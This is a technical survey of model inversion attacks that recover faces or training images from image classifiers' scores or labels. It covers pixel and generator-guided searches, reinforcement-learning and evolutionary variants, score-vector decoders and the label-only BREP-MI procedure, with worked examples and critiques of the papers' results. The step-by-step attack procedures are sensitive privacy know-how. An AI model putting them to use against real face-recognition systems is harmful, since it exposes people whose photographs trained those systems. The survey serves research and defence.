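# Score-based and boundary-based model inversion attacks on image classifiers

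## Searching for an image that the classifier scores highly

A model inversion attack uses a trained image classifier's answers to recover what its inputs look like, for example the face behind a name in a face-recognition model. The classifier under attack is called the target classifier. For each image, it computes a score for every class, which is the probability it assigns to that class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The full list of scores is the score vector. Each time an attacker submits an image and gets an answer, that counts as one query.

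An attacker with score access sees the scores, while one with label-only access sees just the label. Score-based attacks use the scores. Boundary-based attacks work from the decision boundary, the set of images at which the label changes. Either kind may aim at class recovery, which means producing an image typical of a class, such as one person's face. Some attacks aim instead at input reconstruction, which means rebuilding one particular image from the classifier's answer to it.

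The simplest score-based attack searches for an image that the target classifier scores highly for one chosen class, such as an employee's name. The attacker submits an image, reads the score for that class, alters the image and submits it again, hoping that the highest-scoring image will show the employee's face. Someone who has the classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can use calculus to compute the gradient, which shows which changes to the image will raise the score. An attacker with only score access must work this out from the scores themselves.

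### Climbing one pixel at a time

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, gave the attack on faces this form. For an image x and a target class y they define a cost

c(x) = 1 − T_y(x),

where T_y(x) is the target class's score, so the cost falls as the score rises. The search starts from a blank image with every pixel at zero and takes up to 5,000 small steps down the cost, giving up early when 100 steps bring no improvement. A further term can hold side information, such as a blurred photograph of the person. An attacker who knows only a name sets that term to zero.

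"Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures" tested this search on the AT&T face database, which has ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. The paper used three classifiers, each trained on seven photographs per person. The first was softmax regression, which multiplies the pixels by one set of weights per person and turns the totals into probabilities. The second was a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 units, and the third was a stacked denoising autoencoder, which compresses the image through two hidden layers before classifying it. None of them is a convolutional network, the type of classifier that most later attacks target, which detects patterns by sliding small filters across the image. This limits how far the results apply to modern image classifiers.

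The main experiments used exact gradients, computed with full access to the model. Fredrikson and colleagues also approximated the gradient from scores alone. They changed one pixel slightly, divided the change in score by the change in the pixel, and repeated this for every pixel. For an image of d pixels, this takes on the order of 2d queries per step. Their images had about 10,304 pixels, so each step took more than 20,000 queries. Softmax regression took only about six steps, and the attack finished in about a minute with images that looked identical to those made with exact gradients. The two deeper models required thousands of steps, so at roughly 70 milliseconds per query, one face would have taken 50 to 80 days. Rounding the scores also disrupts the method, because it relies on tiny differences between them.

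To test whether people could recognise the recovered faces, Fredrikson and colleagues ran the attack on all 40 names and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw one recovered image beside five real photographs and either picked the matching person or said the person was absent. The right person was among the five in 80% of the trials. For softmax regression, workers answered correctly 75% of the time overall, and when the person was present they picked the right photograph up to 87% of the time. Workers who had completed at least five tasks with at least 75% accuracy came close to 95%. Guessing at random among the six answers would give about 17%. The attack produced fainter or blurrier faces from the other two classifiers, and workers recognised them less often, though still at least twice as often as they would by guessing.

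That is good evidence that a name and a score can yield a recognisable face, but the workers judged images from the exact-gradient version, and the wrong photographs in each line-up showed randomly chosen people, who may have looked nothing like the target. Softmax regression is also an unusually easy case. Its weights for each person form an array the size of the image, which a convolutional network doesn't have, and repeatedly adjusting a blank image to raise the score produces something close to that array.

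### Letting a generator draw the face

Pixel search fares badly on deep convolutional classifiers for a second reason besides its cost. Nearly all arrangements of pixels are noise, and a search that is free to use them will. Later attacks therefore put a generator G between the attacker and the pixels. G is a network trained on public photographs that turns a latent code z, a list of perhaps 100 or 512 numbers, into a realistic face. The attacker now looks for

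z* = argmax over z of T_y(G(z)),

the latent code whose image gets the highest target score. The landscape shrinks from thousands of pixel dimensions to a few hundred, and most of the places left in it are faces. The public photographs need not include the target person. They do need to show the same kind of thing, since a generator of dogs is little help in drawing an employee.

The attacker still lacks the slope, and the attacks from 2022 to 2025 differ mainly in how they search without it. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and learns to favour those that earn higher rewards. The attack, called RLB-MI, trains a new agent for each target class.

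1. The state s is a latent code. Each episode starts from a random one, with every coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution.
2. The agent looks at s and outputs an action a, which is itself a complete latent code.
3. The next state is a blend of the two: s′ = αs + (1 − α)a.
4. The generator draws images from s′ and from a, the target classifier scores them, and the attack computes a reward from the scores.
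5. The agent stores the outcome in a memory and updates its policy from a batch of stored outcomes.

The action in step 2 specifies a destination latent code, so the agent can reach any code in one step. Han and colleagues argue that an agent using the more obvious choice, a small displacement from the current code, gets stuck at a poor local optimum or never converges, because the random starting points vary too widely and small moves cover too little of the space.

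Single-step episodes sufficed in the main experiments because α was 0, which made the next state equal to the action regardless of the starting point. In each of 40,000 episodes, the agent proposes a latent code, receives a reward and adjusts its later proposals. When α is positive, the starting point affects the result, so the agent has to find good images near many different starting points. The recovered faces then vary more, but attack accuracy falls.

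### What the reward tells the search

The reward has three parts:

- r₁ = ln T_y(G(s′)), the log score of the new state's image;
- r₂ = ln T_y(G(a)), the same for the action's image;
- r₃ = ln max(ε, margin), where the margin is the target score minus the highest score of any other class, and ε = 10⁻⁷ prevents the logarithm of a negative number.

The total reward is R = 2r₁ + 2r₂ + 8r₃. When α = 0, the state and action images are the same, so r₁ = r₂ and the reward reduces to 4 ln(target score) + 8 ln max(ε, margin). The table shows this reward for four images.

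| Target score | Highest rival score | Score terms | Margin term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | −18.4 | −128.9 | −147.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | −6.4 | −128.9 | −135.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | −2.0 | −9.6 | −11.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.4 | −1.3 | −1.7 |

In the first two rows, the classifier gives the wrong name both times. An attacker with label-only access could not tell the images apart, but the score attacker can see that the second earns 12 points more. The agent can therefore start learning before it produces an image that the classifier assigns to the target. The logarithm helps most when scores are very low. A classifier with 1,000 identities gives each an average score of 0.001, and moving from 0.001 to 0.01 earns the same 9.2 points as moving from 0.01 to 0.1.

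While a rival class leads, the margin term stays at its floor of −128.9 whatever the rival's score, so lowering that score from 0.7 to 0.5 does not by itself increase the reward. Once the image crosses the decision boundary and the target class leads, the term rises very steeply. An image with scores of 0.40 for the target and 0.41 for the rival receives a total reward of −132.6, and swapping the two scores raises it to −40.4. After that, the term's heavy weight of 8 favours images that the classifier separates clearly from everybody else, because Han and colleagues wanted the term to bring out features that distinguish the target person.

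They tested the attack on convolutional face classifiers for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The private set held 1,000 people, and the generator learned from 30,000 photographs of others. Attack accuracy is the share of recovered images that a separate evaluator network assigned to the intended person. It was 65.9% against VGG16, 80.4% against ResNet-152 and 79.3% against Face.evoLVe. The learning algorithm made a large difference. The 79.3% on Face.evoLVe came from Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied as well as for scoring well. TD3 and DDPG, which lack that bonus, gave 67.7% and 38.0%.

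### Keeping the search among plausible faces

A generator makes noise less likely, but a latent code far from those used in training can still produce a scrambled picture. *MIRROR* (An, Tao and colleagues, 2022) and *Breaking the Black-Box* (Liu, Jiang and Lin, 2024) both focus on this problem, and both use versions of StyleGAN, a generator that works in two stages. A mapping network first turns the random code z into a style vector w, and a synthesis network then generates the face from w. Individual facial features are easier to control through w than through z. However, the usable values of w occupy an irregular region, and a search can leave it without any sign in the classifier's scores.

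MIRROR searches over w with a genetic algorithm. The attacker samples many random faces, queries the classifier with them and keeps those with the highest target scores as the first generation. Pairs of parents then produce children. A candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, and each coordinate of the child comes from the first parent with probability

p = score₁ / (score₁ + score₂).

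The child takes each coordinate from one of its two parents, with probability proportional to that parent's score. If the parents score 0.6 and 0.2, each coordinate has a 75% chance of coming from the better one. The rule still works when both scores are tiny, since a parent at 0.002 is twice as likely to be chosen as one at 0.001. The algorithm then applies small random mutations, and it copies the best member of each generation unchanged into the next. The search ends when that member's score exceeds a chosen level or when the generations run out.

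After mutation, An and colleagues adjust each child to keep it near the codes of ordinary faces. They noticed that the mapping network's values follow bell curves just before its final operation. They therefore map each child back to that point, clip every coordinate to within one standard deviation of its average, and reapply the final operation. The attack needs only the target class's score, not the full score vector.

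CG-MI, the confidence-guided attack of Liu and colleagues, instead searches over z and passes every candidate through the mapping network, which converts any input into a plausible style vector. It searches with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws a batch of codes from a normal distribution, ranks them, and then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for ranking candidates, depends only on the target class's score and gave 62.8% attack accuracy on CelebA. A margin loss gave 71.5%, and the Poincaré loss, which measures the distance between the classifier's whole output and the ideal answer, gave 77.9%. Since CMA-ES uses only the ranking of candidates, the gain presumably comes from the scores of the other classes, which can change that ranking. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against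 Deep Neural Networks*, likewise argue that the standard objective of the leading attacks is sub-optimal.

The two papers seem to disagree about where to search, though less in their measurements than in their wording. An and colleagues call the z space ineffective because similar faces lie scattered all over it, while Liu and colleagues found that a direct search over style vectors collapsed. In MIRROR's comparison, human raters preferred its clipped style vectors to unclipped z codes only 54.8% of the time. The preference rose to 73.3% against unclipped style vectors, and to 86.0% when every layer of the generator had its own unclipped vector, much like the search that collapsed for Liu and colleagues. The problem is an unconstrained search over style vectors, and clipping and the mapping network are two ways to avoid it.

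CG-MI's results show most clearly how much the generator contributes. Liu and colleagues chose a harder and more realistic setting, with a generator trained on FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr, and target classifiers trained on other datasets. CG-MI reached 77.9% on CelebA and 90.9% on FaceScrub, another celebrity dataset. RLB-MI, which they ran with an enlarged version of an older type of generator, reached 29.3% and 33.3%. But when they ran CG-MI with the older type as well, its CelebA result dropped to 32.8%, so most of its advantage there came from the newer generator rather than the search method. The results also depend on how closely the public pictures match the private ones. With a generator trained on faces from artworks, CG-MI reached 24.4% on CelebA and 59.2% on FaceScrub.

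### Searching for a distribution, and a reward without scores

RLB-MI with α = 0 searches for one good latent code. *Distributional Black-Box Model Inversion Attack with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces DBB-MI, an attack that searches for a region of good codes instead. DBB-MI represents each coordinate of z by a mean and a variance. One agent adjusts the means and another adjusts the variances. The attacker can then draw any number of codes from the final distribution.

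Because DBB-MI uses two agents, a rise in score could be due to either, so it draws four images per round. The first comes from the distribution with both changes made, and the second from the distribution the agents proposed before blending. The third is drawn with only the new means changed, and the fourth with only the new variances changed. Both agents' rewards include the log scores of the first two images, and each agent also receives the log score of the image made with only its own change. The training method, MADDPG, lets each agent take the other's actions into account. It reached 85.8% on VGG16, compared with 46.2% for a purely cooperative method and 34.1% for one in which each agent learned alone.

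*PPO-MI* (Shou, 2025) follows the outline of RLB-MI but replaces the learning algorithm with Proximal Policy Optimization, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. It also uses the blend of old state and action as a kind of momentum. Shou assumes score access and describes the target probability as the quantity to maximize, but the printed reward contains no probabilities. It gives 2 points if the state's image receives the target label, 2 more if the action's image does, and a bonus of 8β if the two images receive different labels, where β is an adjustable constant.

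A reward of that kind discards the advantage shown in the first two rows of the table above. Images with target scores of 0.01 and 0.20 earn the same reward if another class scores higher in both, so only the bonus for differing labels pushes the agent to explore. The bonus can also favor a miss. Two hits earn 4 points, while one hit and one miss earn 2 + 8β, so for any β above 0.25 the agent does better by missing with one of its two images. If the experiments used the formula as printed, PPO-MI is a label-only attack in everything except its stated assumptions.

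Three of the papers report results for attacks on the same three networks, all trained on CelebA, which allows a rough comparison. The figures are percentages.

| Target classifier | MIRROR, in Han and colleagues | RLB-MI, in Han and colleagues | RLB-MI, in Bao and colleagues | DBB-MI, in Bao and colleagues | RLB-MI, in Shou | PPO-MI, in Shou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 41.3 | 65.9 | 64.2 | 85.8 | 64.8 | 72.6 |
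| ResNet-152 | 57.0 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 89.8 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| Face.evoLVe | 53.0 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 91.6 | 77.4 | 79.7 |

Bao and colleagues use a strict measure of success, in which the target classifier and the evaluator must both classify the image as the intended person. Even so, the three sets of figures for RLB-MI lie within three points of one another, which is reassuring about that attack and gives some idea of the noise. DBB-MI's lead of 9 to 22 points is much larger than the noise, but PPO-MI's leads on ResNet-152 and Face.evoLVe, about 3 and 2 points, are hardly larger. Shou also calls those two results top-5 figures in the text, which would make them easier to achieve, and gives the attack's budget as 20,000 queries in one place and 40,000 episodes in another. PPO-MI's results therefore deserve less weight than those of the other attacks.

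DBB-MI does not always outperform RLB-MI. On FaceScrub, with a generator trained on other people from the same dataset, RLB-MI did better, at 42.0% against 37.5%. With a generator trained on FFHQ, DBB-MI led by 49.0% to 35.5%. DBB-MI's improvement is odd because the FFHQ generator is less closely matched to the target data. DBB-MI also improved with the FFHQ generator on PubFig83, a set of public figures, rising from 56% to 70%. If the attack covered the 50 private identities that other papers use there, that is a change of seven people.

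### High scores without a likeness

All of these attacks assume that a higher score means a better likeness. This is true within limits, since otherwise none of them would work. But the classifier learned to tell a fixed set of people apart in real photographs, and that training doesn't determine how it should score an image that isn't a photograph of anyone.

The clearest test is an experiment in which Liu and colleagues removed the mapping network from CG-MI and let the same optimiser adjust the style vectors directly. They report that the target classifier gave the resulting images high scores, while the evaluator, a second classifier, gave them low ones. Attack accuracy fell from 77.9% to 0.03%. The intended person was among the evaluator's five best guesses for only 0.09% of the images, which is less than random choice among a thousand names would give. The change made the search space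 both less constrained and harder to search, because it replaced one code of 512 numbers with 14 style vectors of 512 numbers each. A harder search would explain low scores from the target classifier, but not high scores for faces that the evaluator fails to recognise.

An and colleagues found the same problem with gradient-based attacks. Most of the attacks they compared reached scores close to 1.0, although the images ranged from convincing portraits to smears and overlapping faces with misplaced eyes. They attribute this to the classifier learning which features go with which name but not necessarily how the features fit together, so an eye in the wrong place can still count as that person's eye.

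A natural-looking face can also mislead. Some of the realistic portraits that An and colleagues recovered showed the wrong gender, even though the classifier confidently identified them as the target person. They suspect that the classifier relied too heavily on some minor feature of the training photographs. Switching off random neurons during the search reduced these errors, but this requires access to the model's internals. They also enrolled eight people in Microsoft's Azure face service and attacked the resulting model with the score-based version of MIRROR. Azure assigned every recovered image to the intended person, but a second face classifier matched 37.5% of them, or three of the eight people.

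The gap can also widen as the search continues. On the smaller datasets, Han and colleagues saw attack accuracy rise, level off and then decline after about 25,000 training episodes on PubFig83 and 36,000 on FaceScrub. They attributed the decline to overfitting, in which the agent keeps earning reward from quirks of this one classifier that don't correspond to anything in the person's face.

An evaluator is also a classifier and may make some of the same mistakes as the target classifier, so human judgements are a useful check. For the gradient version of MIRROR, An and colleagues showed people the recovered image and asked them to pick out the target person from a set of photographs. When the other photographs showed random people from the training data, 95.7% succeeded. This fell to 78.8% when they showed strangers whom the classifier had mistaken for the target person. Most people could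 therefore tell that the recovered face was closer to the target person's than to those of strangers whose photographs also scored highly.

Attackers can rely less on the raw score. Liu and colleagues generate 200 candidates per person, randomly rescale, stretch and flip each one, and keep the 50 whose target scores stay highest on average. This raised attack accuracy on CelebA from 72.8% to 77.9%. An and colleagues noticed that wrong faces tend to differ from one another in the classifier's runner-up classes. They therefore keep the largest group of candidates that share at least two of their five top-ranked classes, and choose the highest-scoring image from that group.

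## Decoding an image from the full list of scores

A search attack uses scores to judge candidate images, but a score vector is also a compressed description of the input image. A classifier for 530 people turns a 64 × 64 greyscale face, which has 4,096 pixel values, into 530 scores. A second network, called a decoder, can learn to turn those scores back into a face. To train it, the attacker submits public photographs to the target classifier, records the score vector for each, and adjusts the decoder until it can roughly reconstruct the photographs from their vectors.

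The attacker can then use the decoder for input reconstruction or class recovery. For input reconstruction, the attacker feeds in the vector that the classifier returned for someone else's photograph, and the decoder outputs an approximation of that photograph. For class recovery, the attacker feeds in a made-up vector with 1 for the chosen person and 0 for everyone else, hoping to get a typical picture of that person.

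### What the losing scores reveal

A perfect classifier could give every photograph of the same person identical scores. Real classifiers don't, and *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) separates the two parts of the answer by writing the output for an image x of class j as

f(x) = μ_j + δ(x),

where μ_j is the average score vector for the class and δ(x) is this image's departure from it.

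Suppose a classifier knows five employees. Beth looks like Anna, most of Carl's training photographs show him from the side, and Dina is smiling in nearly all of hers. The classifier might then return these invented scores for photographs of Anna:

| Class | Anna's average | Anna in profile | Anna smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beth | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Carl | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
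| Dina | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Eva | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both photographs get the same label and the same top score. Beth has the second-highest average score, which reveals a resemblance. Differences from the average reveal pose and expression. Carl's score is 0.09 above its average for the photograph in profile, and Dina's is 0.09 above its average for the smiling one. A single score is ambiguous, because Carl's might also rise for a dark background. But with hundreds of classes and thousands of examples, the decoder can learn which combinations of scores go with which images, so the attacker doesn't need to know what Carl's photographs look like.

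In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) found this effect in AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their decoder read the logits, the raw class scores that the classifier converts into probabilities. Setting the five largest logits to zero barely worsened the reconstruction, so most of the detail came from classes to which the classifier gave almost no probability. They also recoloured a photograph of a red apple green and blue, and the decoder recovered the colours.

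### Training the decoder

Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, turned the decoder into an attack that needs only score access. Later comparisons call it LB-MI. The attacker doesn't need the classifier's training photographs, only an auxiliary set of the same kind of image. For a target classifier F, a decoder G and auxiliary images a, training minimises the average of

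‖G(F(a)) − a‖²,

the squared difference between each photograph and its reconstruction.

The decoder works roughly like a classifier in reverse. It treats the 530 scores as a one-pixel image with 530 channels. Five transposed convolutional layers enlarge this image to 4 × 4 pixels, then 8 × 8, 16 × 16, 32 × 32 and finally 64 × 64. The last layer outputs one brightness value between 0 and 1 for each pixel.

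Yang and colleagues got better results by replacing each score with log F(a) + c, where c is a constant that the decoder learns. A confident classifier might give two losing classes scores of 0.001 and 0.0001, a difference too small for the decoder to use easily. The logarithms of these scores differ by 2.3, which is also the difference between the original logits.

Yang and colleagues trained their face classifier, a convolutional network, on FaceScrub, from which they had 48,579 photographs of 530 people. They trained the decoder on 195,727 CelebA photographs, after removing 296 celebrities who appear in both collections. The decoder produced recognisable reconstructions of the FaceScrub photographs, although it had never seen any of these people. A decoder trained on held-out FaceScrub photographs did better, and one trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 did poorly. A decoder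 trained on only five of the ten handwritten digits could reconstruct the other five fairly accurately. Yang and colleagues show these results as randomly chosen examples, without a human test or an evaluator, so the examples don't establish how often a reconstruction would identify someone.

The attack needs one query per auxiliary image to train the decoder, which can then decode any number of score vectors without further queries. The attacker can train the decoder in private, but the score vectors paired with the training images have to come from the target classifier. *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that targets that stage.

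### Blur and invented detail

Many images can produce nearly the same score vector. As Dosovitskiy and Brox showed, a decoder trained on squared error learns to draw their average:

G(v) = E[a | F(a) = v].

If the score vector doesn't determine whether a head is turned left or right, the decoder produces a blurred mix of the two. Blur therefore shows which details the scores don't determine, although a weak decoder can add more blur.

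Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, argue that weak decoders caused much of the poor quality of earlier reconstructions. They trained a generator together with a second network that judged whether each image looked real and matched its ImageNet logits. Four people compared 64 pairs of reconstructions with the originals and chose the new decoder's version over an earlier decoder's 87.5% of the time. The reconstructions preserved colour, texture and general background, but not left-right orientation, exact positions or the number of objects. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have lost orientation and position because their training included flipped and shifted copies of each image.

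Their decoder had an advantage that an attacker would usually lack, since it learned from the same training images as the classifiers. A sharper picture can also mislead. In one reconstruction a red T-shirt came out purple with a different design, and nothing in the picture would have warned a viewer who hadn't seen the original. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, express the limit as

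I(X; X̂) ≤ I(X; O),

where X is the original image, X̂ is the reconstruction and O is everything the attacker has observed or already knows. I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A better decoder can use more of the information in the scores, but it has to fill the remaining gaps with whatever is typical.

*Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, to find an image that matches a given set of logits. In a test on 100 images with a classifier of 40 facial attributes, the reconstructions reproduced eyeglasses, hats and neckties more than 97% of the time. This result is of limited significance because the classifier's outputs directly indicate whether those attributes are present, but not what the rest of the face looks like.

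### Working from a shortened list

Many services return only the few highest scores. Yang and colleagues write trunc_m for the operation that keeps the m largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Keeping two scores for the profile photograph in the table above leaves (0.80, 0, 0.12, 0, 0), which still contains some information about the pose.

A decoder trained on full vectors handles such input badly, because it has never seen so many zeros. The solution is to truncate the auxiliary vectors in the same way during training, so that the decoder minimises

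‖G(trunc_m(F(a))) − a‖².

Yang and colleagues tested this with 10, 50, 100 and all 530 scores. The older kind of decoder produced meaningless images when given few scores, while the decoder trained on truncated vectors produced recognisable faces at every setting, though some detail disappeared. In one example, the original photograph showed a face from the side, but the reconstruction faced forward with 10 or 50 scores and turned to the side only with 100. The shorter lists apparently didn't contain enough information about the pose, so the decoder produced the frontal view that was most common in its training set. Classifiers with fewer classes showed the same pattern, since their full vectors are already short.

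Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured a similar loss in vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They asked whether a picture contained a particular object, then tried to predict the object's properties from the logits of the one-word answer. With Qwen3-VL-8B, predictions of the object's colour from the top two logits were correct 14% of the time, barely better than chance at 12%. With 30 to 40 logits, accuracy reached 84%. With only the top 20 logits visible for each answer, as in many commercial services, it was between 37% and 48%. The logits also leaked properties that the question hadn't mentioned. In two of the tasks, 100 queries were enough to beat chance, and the gains levelled off at around 5,000. The results suggest that returning 20 scores instead of all of them reduces the leak but doesn't stop it, although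 predicting a colour is much easier than reconstructing an image.

### Where the attacker gets someone else's scores

Input reconstruction is useful only to an attacker who has the scores but not the photograph. Ordinary score access doesn't put an attacker in that position, because anyone who submits a photograph already has it. Liu and Zhu therefore treat a separately observed score vector as an extra assumption. Label-only access doesn't provide such a vector. An attacker could try to estimate scores from labels before training a decoder, but would still need some classifier output for the unseen photograph.

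Yang and colleagues suggest that people may reveal their own scores, for example by posting results from apps that rate beauty or guess age. This is a real danger if an app publishes a long list of scores, but a beauty rating is usually a single number. Their experiments used up to 530 scores, so they provide little evidence of what one rating would reveal. A more worrying case is a company that deletes its users' photographs but keeps or shares the complete score vectors because they look harmless.

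Yang and colleagues also consider an attacker who develops a classifier, distributes it, and later obtains the scores it gives to users' photographs. This attacker can train the classifier and decoder together so that the scores preserve more of each image. On FaceScrub, joint training cut the average reconstruction error on new photographs from 0.1072 to 0.0085, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.8%.

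The developer might not even need to alter the classifier. When Yang and colleagues left it unchanged and added CelebA photographs to the decoder's training set, the error fell from 0.1072 to 0.0083. The decoder with the higher error had been trained only on the classifier's own training photographs. The classifier was probably so confident about those photographs that the decoder could learn little from their losing scores about how the classifier would score new ones.

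### Asking for a person instead of a photograph

Class recovery needs no scores from anyone else, since the attacker can write down a vector with 1 for Anna and 0 for everyone else. But the decoder may not have been trained on any vector like this. Most auxiliary photographs show strangers, and the classifier tends to spread its scores for a stranger over several people. Even for a photograph of Anna, the other people's scores would be small but not zero, and they hold much of the detail. Dosovitskiy and Brox tried activating one ImageNet class at a time and got something like an average of the class, which was often hard to interpret.

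Yang and colleagues reduce the mismatch by training the decoder with m = 1, so that it receives only the highest score for each auxiliary image, with zeros elsewhere. In their comparison, this decoder produced recognisable frontal faces for FaceScrub identities. A decoder trained on full vectors did not, and neither did the gradient-based attack of Fredrikson and colleagues, run against the same convolutional classifier.

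The averaging formula shows why the improved version is still weak. With only the top score left, the decoder learns the average of the auxiliary photographs that the classifier assigns to Anna. If Anna isn't in the auxiliary set, these are all photographs of strangers whom the classifier mistakes for her. Few of them are likely to score close to 1, so the decoder also has to extrapolate. The result may show features that the strangers share with Anna, such as the shape of the eyes, but it can't include a detail that none of them has. Yang and colleagues again offer example images as evidence. In later comparisons with search attacks, LB-MI has low attack accuracy.

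### Training on generated images

Suitable photographs can be hard to collect, especially for a specialised medical classifier. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with images from Stable Diffusion XL, a public model that generates images from text. The attacker needs to know what each class means and then proceeds as follows.

1. Ask the image model for realistic pictures of each class, and discard any that the target classifier assigns to another class.
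2. Choose a picture from each class and add increasing amounts of random noise until the label changes, keeping the noisy copies made before that point.
3. Remove pictures whose score vectors lie unusually near to or far from the averages of other classes.
4. Train the decoder on the remaining pictures and their score vectors.

Ye and colleagues compared this decoder with one trained on the target classifier's real training set. The error is the mean squared difference between the reconstruction and the original image. The last columns give the percentage of reconstructions that the target classifier assigned to the correct class.

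| Data | Error, generated images | Error, real images | Correct class, generated images | Correct class, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.061 | 0.042 | 91.2 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.316 | 0.283 | 60.8 | 67.1 |
| Skin cancer | 0.174 | 0.168 | 78.1 | 79.6 |

Without the noisy copies, the error rose substantially, to 0.28 on MNIST, 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.54 on the skin images. The copies probably help because clean generated pictures are too typical of their class, so the decoder gets too few of the less certain scores that real photographs receive.

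Generated images can therefore come close to replacing real ones in these tests, but the tests are less demanding than face reconstruction. The skin classifier has only two classes and its scores add up to 1, so the score vector holds no more information than a single number. No decoder could use that to redraw the particular shape of a patient's lesion. The small gap between the two decoders on that dataset may mean only that both produced similar average images. The evaluation also used the target classifier to score the reconstructions, which is as lenient a test here as it was for the search attacks.

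Ye and colleagues also built a collection of cats, dogs and birds from video frames that were presumably not in the image model's training data. The classifier assigned 69% of those reconstructions to the correct class. However, the image model could already generate cats, dogs and birds, and it would not be able to generate a private employee's face from a name. An attacker might get around this by generating strangers' faces, since the decoder of Yang and colleagues needed only photographs of other people, but Ye and colleagues did not test their method on faces.

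## Moving away from the decision boundary using labels alone

Search attacks and decoders both need scores. An attacker with label-only access gets just one class name for each image, and that name can stay the same while the underlying scores change. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced BREP-MI in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, and they present it as the first model inversion attack to work under this restriction. BREP-MI attempts class recovery and, like the search attacks, looks for a good latent code for a generator trained on public photographs. It tests how far a latent code can move in random directions before the label changes, and uses this in place of a score.

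### Distance as a substitute for the score

Kahla and colleagues want to maximise m(z), the margin of the image generated from latent code z, which was also part of RLB-MI's reward. A label gives only the sign of m(z), which is positive when the classifier names the target. To do without its size, the attack relies on an argument in three steps:

1. Typical images of a class lie far from the decision boundary.
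2. If the attacker labels points on a sphere around a latent code, the wrong labels show on which side the boundary is near.
3. Moving away from the wrong labels therefore leads to a typical image.

Finding the nearby boundary is mostly a geometric problem, but the claim about typical images depends on how people's faces vary and how a classifier separates them.

Moving away from the decision boundary is a reasonable strategy. Suppose Anna and Beth look alike. A generated face close to the boundary between them has features of both, and a small change switches the classifier's label from one to the other. Moving the face farther into Anna's side removes the features that suggest Beth, so it becomes more clearly Anna's. Kahla and colleagues infer that a point represents its class better the farther it lies from the boundary, and treat the centre of the class as a good representative.

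*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes the attack as steering towards dense regions of the class, but distance from the decision boundary doesn't measure density. A dense region contains many of Anna's photographs, and labels don't show how many photographs a region contains. An image can also be far from every boundary because no other employee looks anything like it, even if Anna has never looked like that either.

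### Growing a sphere inside the class

With the settings that Kahla and colleagues chose by hand, the attack on one class runs as follows.

1. Generate random faces and query the classifier with them until one gets the target label. Its latent code becomes z. Set the radius R to 2.
2. Draw 32 random directions u₁ to u₃₂, each a vector of length 1. Generate an image from each code z + Ru_n and query the classifier with it.
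3. If all 32 images get the target label, record z as the best code so far, multiply R by 1.3 and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise compute the estimate g = (1/32) Σ φ(z + Ru_n) u_n, where φ is 0 for the target label and −1 for any other label.
5. Propose the new code z + αg, with step size α = min(R/3, 3). Keep it if its image gets the target label. If not, stay at z. Either way, go back to step 2.
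6. Stop when more than 1,000 rounds have passed at one radius without 32 target labels, and output the best recorded code.

The function φ replaces the score. A point with the right label adds nothing to the sum, and a point with the wrong label adds the opposite of its direction. The estimate g therefore points, on average, away from the wrong labels, hence the name "boundary repulsion".

The labels give a useful direction only when some of the 32 points on the sphere are labelled right and others wrong. If all 32 are right, g is zero, and if all are wrong, g is the average of 32 random vectors, so its direction is random. Enlarging the sphere keeps part of it across the boundary as z moves further into the class, and rejecting steps that leave the class keeps z away from regions where every label is wrong.

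This is also why the attack has to start from a face that the classifier already labels as the target. Unlike scores, labels can't be used to judge which of two faces outside that class is closer to the target.

### Working through a flat case

An example with two dimensions and four directions is enough to show a full round. The point z is at the origin, and the boundary is a vertical line at distance 1 to its left, with the target class to the right of the line. The radius is 2.

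| Direction | Point on the circle | Label | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (2, 0) | target | (0, 0) |
| 90° | (0, 2) | target | (0, 0) |
| 180° | (−2, 0) | other | (1, 0) |
| 270° | (0, −2) | target | (0, 0) |

The sum is (1, 0), and dividing by four gives g = (0.25, 0). With a step size of 2/3, z moves about 0.17 to the right, directly away from the boundary, so its distance from the boundary grows from 1 to about 1.17. Six such moves bring it to distance 2, where the circle just fits inside the class. The radius then grows to 2.6 and the moves start again. Since nothing on the right stops it, z would keep moving right indefinitely.

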